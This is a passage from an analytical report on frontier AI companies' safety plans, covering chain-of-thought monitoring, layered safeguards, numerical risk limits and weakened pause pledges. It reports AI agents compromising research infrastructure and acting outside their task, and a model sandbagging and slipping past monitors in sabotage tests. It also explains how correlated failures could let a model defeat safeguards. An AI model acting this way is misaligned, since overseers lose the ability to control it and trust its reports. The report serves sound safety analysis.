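| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
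| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The remaining four companies have none. The gap between the top three and the rest is too large for the counting method to explain, but smaller differences mean less. FLI's staff took over Stein-Perlman's list from July 2025, so the earlier and later entries may not follow quite the same standard. The list also counts a minor paper the same as a major one. OpenAI has 12 fewer publications than Google DeepMind but a higher grade, so the panel evidently did not grade by the total.

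The same three companies also fund outside research. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research set up by the British government's AI Security Institute. FLI lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its staff mentor outside researchers. FLI found no formal mentoring or grants at the other six companies, although several of them release their models' weights.

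### Detection and prevention

Some panelists criticized the lack of plans and also doubted the methods themselves. One reviewer argued that interpretability cannot be a company's main technical safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". The reviewer added that catching "most" problems leaves some uncaught, and that focusing on a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it.

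The point about "most" problems applies to Amodei's goal for 2027. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have also become less ambitious. In December 2025 they announced that they were shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole neural networks to methods they can test on practical tasks. They cited successes, such as getting a model to reveal a secret goal, but said these relied on a highly incomplete understanding of how models work.

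Detection can still prevent harm. If a developer discovers before release that a model has a hidden aim, it can withhold the model. Once the model is in use, an alert can help if it comes early enough, somebody has the authority to act on it, and people can undo what the model has already done.

OpenAI's long-running model met these conditions. Another incident that July came closer to the reviewer's fear. *Research acceleration* (2026) recounts that AI agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, which the company discovered only afterward. OpenAI was still able to shut down the service it used for training and bring it back with tighter restrictions, which people could not do after a real loss of control. It also paused some training for two weeks after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki writes that the agents involved respected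 one limit, on manipulating people, but took other actions plainly outside their task.

Developers can also weaken a detector by training a model to stop triggering it. If they train the model until the alerts stop, it may have stopped misbehaving, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the detector misses. Developers can't tell which from the absence of alerts alone. This is why OpenAI and Z.ai endorse a principle against training that encourages a model to hide its reasoning.

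The reviewer is right that a model's danger depends on its setting, but this is a weak objection to the published plans. The same model may be harmless in a sealed test and dangerous with access to a bank's network, and studying its internals alone would not reveal the difference. Google DeepMind's second line of defence and OpenAI's security measures are meant to control the setting, and neither company proposes to rely on interpretability alone.

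Another reviewer extended the criticism to alignment itself, saying that some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably happened because alignment worked "too well". Models flattered vulnerable users or obeyed malicious ones. This argument is persuasive if alignment means doing what the user asks, which Pachocki calls goal alignment and distinguishes from value alignment, or acting on sound principles even when instructions are unclear or harmful. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person because the person seems to want agreement has failed at value alignment. The reviewer's examples are better evidence that companies have achieved goal alignment, which is easier, than that value alignment would not help.

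### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step, in what developers call a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI checks whether its alignment methods work mainly by reading this text for signs of bad intentions. One panellist dismissed the practice as "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method" that companies present as if it revealed a model's genuine reasoning.

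This mostly misdescribes OpenAI's method. Fine-tuning means further training, and the idea is to leave the chain of thought out of training as far as possible. Pachocki explains that OpenAI rewards the model for its results and does not supervise the steps in between, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Much of a modern model's ability comes from reasoning in writing, just as a person may need paper to do long division, so the text is not simply an explanation added afterwards. A monitor that reads this text can catch plans that the model must write down to carry out, but it may miss anything simple enough to do without writing.

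The evidence now gives more support to the panellist's doubts about whether the method is trustworthy. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had also told FLI that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models, to a limited extent. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

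Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. All three trends seem likely to persist because they come with greater capability or wider use.

In OpenAI's partial defence, most of the bad results come from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules on the company's alignment tests. OpenAI also found no sign of coded messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. But if Astra is flagged less often partly because it reveals less, some of the apparent improvement in its behaviour could be better concealment. OpenAI's tests of what Astra does are more reassuring on this point than anything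 the company found in the chain of thought.

Pachocki hopes to combine a model's written reasoning with direct measurements of its internal activity, and thinks the problems may be solvable. For now, monitoring written reasoning provides useful evidence, but it is becoming less reliable as the models that need it become more capable.

### When layered defences work

The developers' best reply to all these objections is that no single method has to be perfect. OpenAI compares its approach with aerospace and nuclear power, where engineers use several safeguards so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". Bowman's bumpers and Google DeepMind's two lines of defence apply the same idea.

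The arithmetic can be impressive. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses one harmful action in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. Three mediocre safeguards have produced a rather good one. A critic who points out that each layer has holes has not yet shown that the whole arrangement is unsafe.

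The result depends on independence. Suppose instead that in 5% of cases the model has some ability that defeats all three safeguards at once, such as recognising when it is under observation. To keep each safeguard's overall miss rate at 10%, let each miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases, independently. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05,

or one time in twenty, which is fifty times worse. Yet a company that tested each safeguard separately would measure the same 10% failure rate as before. It could discover the problem only by testing all the safeguards together, against a model that was really trying to get past them. OpenAI does say that it tests its defences from end to end as well as one at a time.

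There are good reasons to expect a superhuman system to produce failures of this kind. Unlike an aircraft part, a misaligned model might look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Skill at computer security could help it break out of a restricted environment and alter the records that monitors rely on. The safeguards may also share a weakness because AI is part of all of them. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, so that protection improves along with capability. That would help if the defending models are trustworthy, but if training has given them the same flaw as the model they are guarding against, several layers could fail for the same reason.

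Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts on average, a model that makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting past it at least once. OpenAI noted in July that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Occasional failures may be tolerable when people can repair the harm, and developers can learn from them, but for an irreversible loss of control, the relevant measure is the total risk over the system's whole life.

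Layered defences work well for systems that make mistakes more or less at random and for systems weak enough that people can detect and repair the failures, but they are much less effective against a system that can work out what its safeguards have in common. No developer in the index had published evidence of how often its own layers would fail together in such a case, and that rate is roughly what a quantitative safety plan would have to include.

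### Plans and timetables

These gaps are more serious if little time is left to close them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had built the equivalent of a research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale or stop. They also had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

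An automated researcher could help build its own successor, which could help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. This could make AI progress much faster and leave people understanding less and less of the work. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

OpenAI's main answer is to use its automated researcher for alignment work as well. The case for this is reasonable. Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations soon without help from more powerful AI. Past advances in alignment have also tended to come from general progress in AI. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only once models reasoned in writing.

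OpenAI would be relying on a system to help solve alignment before anyone had shown that the system itself was aligned. Anthropic faces the same problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic acknowledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy that AI will do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that a model skilled at deception could compromise those assessments. The approach could still work, because people can check an alignment proposal without being able to invent it, and an early automated researcher might be both useful and easy to supervise. Developers could then use each trusted system to help check a slightly stronger one. This works as long as checking keeps up with capability, and the decline in OpenAI's ability to monitor its models' reasoning suggests that it may not.

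Other companies have less precise dates or none. Amodei's 2027 target is for better tools to detect problems, not for fixing them. FLI describes Anthropic as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence and says it emphasises recursive self-improvement, so Anthropic needs a complete plan at least as urgently as OpenAI does. In an essay on "personal superintelligence" for everyone, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised rigour about the risks but did not set out a method.

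OpenAI's Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. But in the same essay, Pachocki said that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because this was the only way to remain at the frontier.

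## Limits on catastrophic risk that companies have not set

A company that keeps building more capable models before it can reliably align and monitor them is accepting some risk of catastrophe. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set numerical limits on the risk of an accident. SaferAI looked for such limits in the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers and found none.

### From a risk tolerance to a pause

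SaferAI bases its scoring on a method that Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, assembled from the practice of older industries and of AI companies. It starts with a risk tolerance, set for a fixed period such as a year. If the severity is hard to measure, the company can describe a bad outcome in words and put a limit on its probability. One example in the paper is no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. (The 10% illustrates the format and would be an alarming limit in real life.)

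No one can measure such a probability directly from an AI model, so the company needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen with an estimate for each step. Nuclear engineers build these by tracing a fault forward to its consequences and an accident back to its possible causes. For an AI model, a panel of experts might estimate which hacking task it would have to complete before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points.

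Success at that task can then serve as a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is. The company pairs it with a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the matching control threshold. If they don't, the company pauses development or deployment until they do.

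A company's risk tolerance and its model's capabilities together determine how strong its safeguards must be. A company that makes its models more capable must improve its safeguards, accept more risk or stop. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice developers can adjust little besides capability. They also argue that the method need not delay a release by much, because a company can choose its tolerance, build its risk models and set its thresholds before it finishes training. Only the measurements and a search for unexpected dangers would remain.

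### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that ten groups a year make a serious attempt at a biological attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. With help from an unprotected AI model, the chance rises to 0.5%. If all ten groups use the model, the added risk per year is

10 × (0.5% − 0.1%) = 4%.

Strictly, this is an average of 0.04 extra attacks per year. The chance of at least one attack rises by 3.9 percentage points, so treating the average as a 4-point rise in probability is close enough.

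The company has set a limit of 0.1% added risk per year. Its safeguards must therefore remove

1 − (0.1% ÷ 4%) = 97.5%

of the increase. If testers find that the safeguards remove only 95%, the remaining risk is 0.2%, twice the limit, and the company has to improve them or hold the model back.

If the next model raises each group's chance to 0.9%, the added risk doubles to 8%, and the safeguards must remove 98.75% of it. A company that kept its old safeguards, which were just good enough before, would be at twice its limit. Campos and colleagues worry about this kind of drift in companies that have not stated a tolerance.

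### Capability thresholds without a limit

Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* use capability thresholds, but a capability threshold alone does not specify how much catastrophic risk a company will accept.

Amazon's framework, for example, defines its thresholds as "model capabilities within specified risk domains that could cause severe public safety risks". For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, the threshold is a model that gives "material uplift", enough for a non-expert to produce and use such a weapon reliably. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 25% for stating a risk tolerance in words, because the framework never sets one explicitly and leaves readers to infer it from the thresholds. They gave it 0% for stating a tolerance with a probability. They recommended that Amazon state a tolerance for each risk area, separate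 from its thresholds.

The words "could" and "severe" are vague. A capability that could cause a disaster might do so once in ten years or once in ten million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability might lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too lax, but it can also make it too strict, because a worrying capability does little harm if malicious people have no access to the model or if society has good defences.

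Some frameworks include numerical thresholds. One of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is reached when a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores. These figures make it easier to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. But they measure the model, so even precise thresholds don't show what chance of disaster a company finds acceptable.

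### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The 65 criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Within each group, SaferAI set the weights by its own judgement of what matters. Stelling and colleagues gave 780 scores, each with a suggested improvement. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two other researchers then checked all the scores for consistency.

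Each score is one of seven values: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with a capability threshold that is far too high. SaferAI discloses that it helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42.

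In the study's latest revision, from 2026, every company scores below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. The table shows the three criteria that make up most of this score.

| Company | Tolerance in words | With a probability | Probability and severity in figures | Score for setting a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
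| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Anthropic, G42, Microsoft and Amazon (each) | 25% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere (each) | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Meta did best because it lists catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. xAI's figure is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it applies only to misuse. It is a little odd that OpenAI got 10% in the second column partly for its rough figures while xAI got nothing for its own, though this changes the final column by less than three points.

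SaferAI's marking scheme explains much of this pattern. The three criteria equally share 80% of the marks for setting a tolerance. The other 20% is for how the company chose it, including whether it consulted regulators or the public, and only Google DeepMind earned any of these marks. A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words but gave no probability would score about 27% (100% ÷ 3 × 0.8). One that set a full numerical limit for every risk would score 80%, even if it had consulted nobody. Every company scores below 25% largely because none has attached a probability to the harm it describes.

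Writing down a risk tolerance would raise a company's overall rating only modestly, and the low ratings have many other causes. Setting a tolerance counts for 35% of one of the four groups, or 8.75% of the total. If Anthropic's score on this criterion rose from 7% to 80%, its overall score would go from 34% to about 40%.

The later links in the chain are somewhat stronger. These are the scores of the five companies that also appear in the FLI index:

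| Company | Risk indicators | Control indicators | Argument that the two keep risk within the tolerance | Policy of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 33% | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 24% | 38% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 33% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 21% | 21% | 10% | 50% |

Google DeepMind leads on control indicators partly because it ties its thresholds to published levels of computer security and explains why each level suits a given threat. Companies' thresholds for safeguards against misuse are much vaguer. No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical target for these safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's restrictions succeed. The 97.5% in the invented example is a target of this kind. Without one, a company has no clear way to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

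The third column of scores depends on the risk limit. A company can't show that its safeguards keep risk below a limit it hasn't set, so even Google DeepMind's 50% reflects careful reasoning about threats more than a demonstration that the remaining risk is acceptable.

These scores describe documents from 2025, some of which companies have since replaced. For example, the study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* dates the policy's substantially rewritten successor to 24 February 2026. The gap seems to remain after the revisions. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

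### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to less than one in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between limits of this kind, British practice is to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means an operator must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

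An AI developer could not simply copy a limit from another industry, because those limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The two limits differ by a factor of 100,000, although both countries have competent regulators.

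Even the most lenient of these would be very demanding for AI. If each attack in the invented example killed 1,000 people, the company's limit of 0.1% per year would be a thousand times looser than the British limit. To meet the British limit, the company's safeguards would have to remove 99.9975% of the added risk instead of 97.5%.

Showing that they do so would be harder still. If a safeguard passes every one of a series of independent tests, a common rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below three divided by the number of tests. Showing a failure rate below 2.5% therefore takes 120 tests without a failure, and showing one below 0.0025% takes 120,000. The tests would also have to resemble what real attackers do, which is difficult to arrange even for one test.

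Aviation and nuclear engineers avoid this problem by estimating how often individual parts fail and combining those estimates in a model of the whole system. They have long experience with the parts, and they can study how one failure leads to another. An AI developer has much less evidence to work from, and its safeguards may share weaknesses.

Published proposals for AI mostly specify the form of a limit but not the figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, with the safeguards for each decided in advance. Its co-authors include Robert Trager, one of the seven reviewers for the latest FLI index.

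Whoever sets a limit must also decide which dangers it covers. American regulators once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), each set at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. An AI company that set a separate small limit for each of twenty dangers could accept a large total risk.

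For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes. That increase could be measured against a world without AI or one in which competitors have already released similar models. With the second baseline, each company can call its own contribution small because the others are reckless. Stelling and colleagues found versions of this baseline in several frameworks. Meta's threshold, for instance, applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, however, argues that a fixed standard could put a careful company at a disadvantage without making anyone safer.

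### Why loss of control is harder to calculate

The invented example used the number of attempts, the chance of success with and without AI, and the share of the increase that safeguards remove. All of these are uncertain for biological attacks, but a company can get some evidence by studying past attempts and by running trials in which one group plans a task with the model's help and another plans it without.

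Almost none of this is available for loss of control. No AI system has ever permanently escaped human control, so there is no past rate to start from. Koessler and colleagues treat loss of control as a new risk rather than an increase in an old one, so a limit would have to apply to the total risk. They also note that people have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail, and that risk estimation works poorly for rare, extreme events and for dangers nobody has thought of.

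The uncertainty is also different because whether a particular model has a hidden aim is a single fact, the same for every copy of that model. Ten terrorist groups succeed or fail more or less separately, so it makes sense to talk about an average. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has a hidden aim. A million tasks without trouble would be reassuring if a misaligned model would probably have revealed itself by then, but would mean little if such a model would wait for a better opportunity. The developer's estimate then depends almost entirely on how it thinks a misaligned model would behave, which is what it knows least about.

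Severity is no easier to estimate. A company can put a rough cost on a power cut, but if the worst outcome is that humanity permanently loses control of its future, the expected harm is a tiny, poorly known probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Raising the estimated probability from one in a million to one in a thousand makes the expected harm a thousand times greater.

The frameworks reflect this difficulty. In its September 2025 version, Google DeepMind wrote that it did not associate its misalignment thresholds with "explicit risk acceptance criteria" because they were exploratory. xAI did not set a tolerance for loss of control. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for control indicators that apply to a model's own actions rather than to human misuse. OpenAI scored highest, at 50%, for listing conditions that would show a misaligned model to be safe, such as being unable to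 carry out tasks autonomously. A company can test for that, but OpenAI is trying to build autonomous researchers, which would not meet this condition.

A company can choose a limit before it can show that a model meets it. It could say today that it will not accept more than a one in 10,000 chance per year that one of its models copies itself beyond the company's reach and keeps running. This fits Campos and colleagues' format, which describes an outcome in words and sets a limit on its probability. Choosing the limit means deciding how much danger the benefits are worth, which doesn't require solving the alignment problem. If the company then found that its own experts' estimates ranged from one in 1,000 to one in ten, it would know that it shouldn't proceed. This may be one reason companies are reluctant to choose a number.

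### The case against a numerical limit

The best argument against numerical limits is that the estimates behind them are unreliable. In the invented example, the ten attempts per year could easily be one or a hundred. The safeguards would have to remove 75% of the increase if there were one attempt, and 99.75% if there were a hundred. A company that announced a target of exactly 97.5% would be claiming more precision than it had.

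The uncertainty also lets a company cheat, perhaps without quite realising it. If a release depends on the estimate being below 0.1%, people who want the release will find reasons to assume fewer attempts or better safeguards. The number may then make a decision look more scientific than it was. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give different steps to different assessors. For a biological weapon, one expert might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the material and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that neither could easily steer the final result.

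Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that its maker can't foresee all the consequences or be responsible for them. This is reasonable, but it mainly concerns what a limit should cover. A limit could cover single events that cause large-scale harm and leave out, for example, the effects on workers whose jobs AI takes over. Koessler and colleagues think the case for a limit is strongest where no other company stands between the developer and the harm.

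Choosing a numerical limit also means deciding how to value human lives and future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. People disagree about these questions, and an AI company has no special authority to settle them.

The reply to this last objection is that companies already make these judgements. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company deciding to release a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, perhaps a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious person acquires a biological weapon. The company is making that judgement even if it doesn't state a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 survey, defines mitigation as steps that make harm less likely or less severe, which excludes accepting a risk. Describing safeguards, even at length, therefore doesn't tell the public how much risk a company has accepted.

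Rough estimates can also be useful. For any number of attempts from one to a hundred, the company in the example needs safeguards that remove at least 75% of the increase. If tests show that they remove only half, the company is over its limit anywhere in that range and doesn't need to settle the number of attempts. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that they are acceptable. And it lets the company compare dangers, so that it doesn't spend heavily on a small one while neglecting a larger one.

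As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define numerical limits, use them to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. Until the estimates improve, companies should consider the numbers but not be bound by them. This seems right, and it answers most of the objections, which are about obeying a number mechanically. It is also compatible with SaferAI's criterion on tolerance, since a company can earn nearly all the marks by stating a limit, whatever weight it later gives to its estimates.

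### What the law requires

Campos et al. and Koessler et al. both think regulators should ideally set the limit, because the public bears the risk. Airlines, for example, don't choose their own acceptable rate of crashes. So far, the main legal requirements for AI developers let companies set their own limits.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, so a company could keep its promise without estimating a probability.

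The European Union's code of practice is more demanding. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set a clear, measurable threshold of acceptable risk for each serious risk they have identified, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). They must also explain how the thresholds guide their decisions and why the approach ensures safety, and leave a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail. This is close to the chain that SaferAI scores, although a measurable threshold need not be a probability of harm. The institute's document describes the boundary of acceptable risk in Anthropic's policy at the time as qualitative.

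The code does not supply the figure. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but this threshold only determines which models face the extra duties. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect guide to risk, useful for choosing which models to examine but unsuitable for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

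California's SB 53 also leaves the limit to the company, though a framework must cover models in internal use as well as released ones. Developers can be fined for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to be honest about what they will do but may also discourage them from being specific. A company that promises to keep a risk below 0.1% per year and then reports an estimate of 0.3% has clearly broken its promise, whereas if it had promised to avoid "severe" risk, a court would first have to decide what the word meant.

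## Promises to halt development and how they changed

A developer that sets a limit on risk also has to decide what to do if it exceeds that limit, and a plan for controlling a model raises the same question. Suppose a company's monitors keep catching a new model trying to switch off its own logs, even after three weeks of retraining. If the company has promised to stop development in this situation, the plan puts some constraint on what it does next. Otherwise, the people who want to finish the model can treat the alerts as one consideration among many.

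A useful promise to halt specifies what triggers it, which work stops, and the conditions for resuming that work. Someone also needs the authority to carry it out. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, so a breach does not oblige the company to halt deployment.

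FLI and SaferAI both look for promises to halt development, but SaferAI gave none of the five companies they both rate more than 50% for its policy on pausing.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic's statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

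The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached the third level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own. Anthropic would pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures in place. It would not deploy a third-level model until thorough testing by experts had found no risk of catastrophe. The company acknowledged that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, so it accepted that a pause could be long.

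Anthropic also said it would judge how much risk a model added by comparing it with search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' language models. It wrote in a footnote that a dangerous rival model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Anthropic kept the promise for more than two years but changed the rules around it, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it made the self-copying tasks a trigger for more testing rather than for automatic stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought that the level of self-copying ability it had first considered needed third-level protection. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. Two months later it narrowed its security standard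 so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders.

Each change may have been sensible, but a company can weaken a promise to halt without changing the promise itself, by making the trigger harder to reach or by accepting weaker safeguards as adequate. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

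The rewrite of February 2026 removed that commitment. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
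- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Critics worry most about this case, and it may well be the actual one. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

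In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might also pause development in other situations. The July version says it "would strongly consider" doing so. This is better than saying nothing, but it commits the company only to considering a pause.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of these changes are much larger than others.

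OpenAI's promise changed the least. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could not continue developing a model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards. Version 2, from April 2025, keeps a halt at the critical level, but only until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate. It also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but the company itself decides whether it has met them.

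Google DeepMind weakened its promise in steps. In 2024 it wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the response "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment, so the company could still pause but would not break its framework by continuing.

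Meta's first framework had the plainest instruction of all for models in its highest risk tier: "Stop". Meta has since replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations", which assumes that adequate mitigations exist, even though a promise to halt is most useful when they don't.

California's fines give companies another reason to prefer softer wording, but they can't explain the earliest changes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which came before the law.

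### Whether one company should pause alone

Anthropic has given the fullest defence of dropping the promise. It argues in its current policy that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

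Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. No pause had made anything worse, but Anthropic gave up the promise because it thought such a situation was likely.

FLI's reviewers called the companies' changes a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They object that conditions tied to competitors invite a race to the bottom. If every developer may relax its standards because another has, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic gave a very similar reason in 2023 for ignoring its rivals' models.

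An example with invented numbers shows when each side is right. Two companies are building equally capable models, and each can continue or pause until its safeguards are ready. The table gives the total risk of catastrophe under two assumptions about what happens if only one company pauses.

| What the companies do | Total risk if a lone pause helps | Total risk if a lone pause backfires |
|---|---|---|
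| Both continue | 10% | 10% |
| One pauses, the other continues | 7% | 12% |
| Both pause | 2% | 2% |

If much of the danger comes from each company's own models, a lone pause helps because there is one fewer dangerous system. Pausing lowers the total risk from 10% to 7% if the rival continues, and from 7% to 2% if the rival also pauses. In that case the reviewers are right, because a company that waits for its rival leaves the world in more danger than necessary.

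If the careful company pauses alone, the risk rises if the careless one gains its customers, staff and influence. When the rival is certain to continue, pausing raises the risk from 10% to 12%, so Anthropic is right that an unconditional promise to pause could do harm. Pausing together is still by far the best outcome, so it makes sense for a company to promise to pause if its rival does. But if both companies make that promise and each waits for the other to pause first, both can keep their promises while the risk stays at 10%.

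One of them could go first. If there is a probability *q* that the rival follows, the expected risk is

2% × *q* + 12% × (1 − *q*) = 12% − 10% × *q*,

which is below 10% whenever *q* is more than one in five. Going first can therefore be worthwhile even if the rival will probably not follow. Anthropic's policy requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors before it promises to match them, which is a much higher bar. The result does depend on how badly a lone pause backfires. If it raised the risk to 40% instead of 12%, the chance of the rival following would have to be almost four in five.

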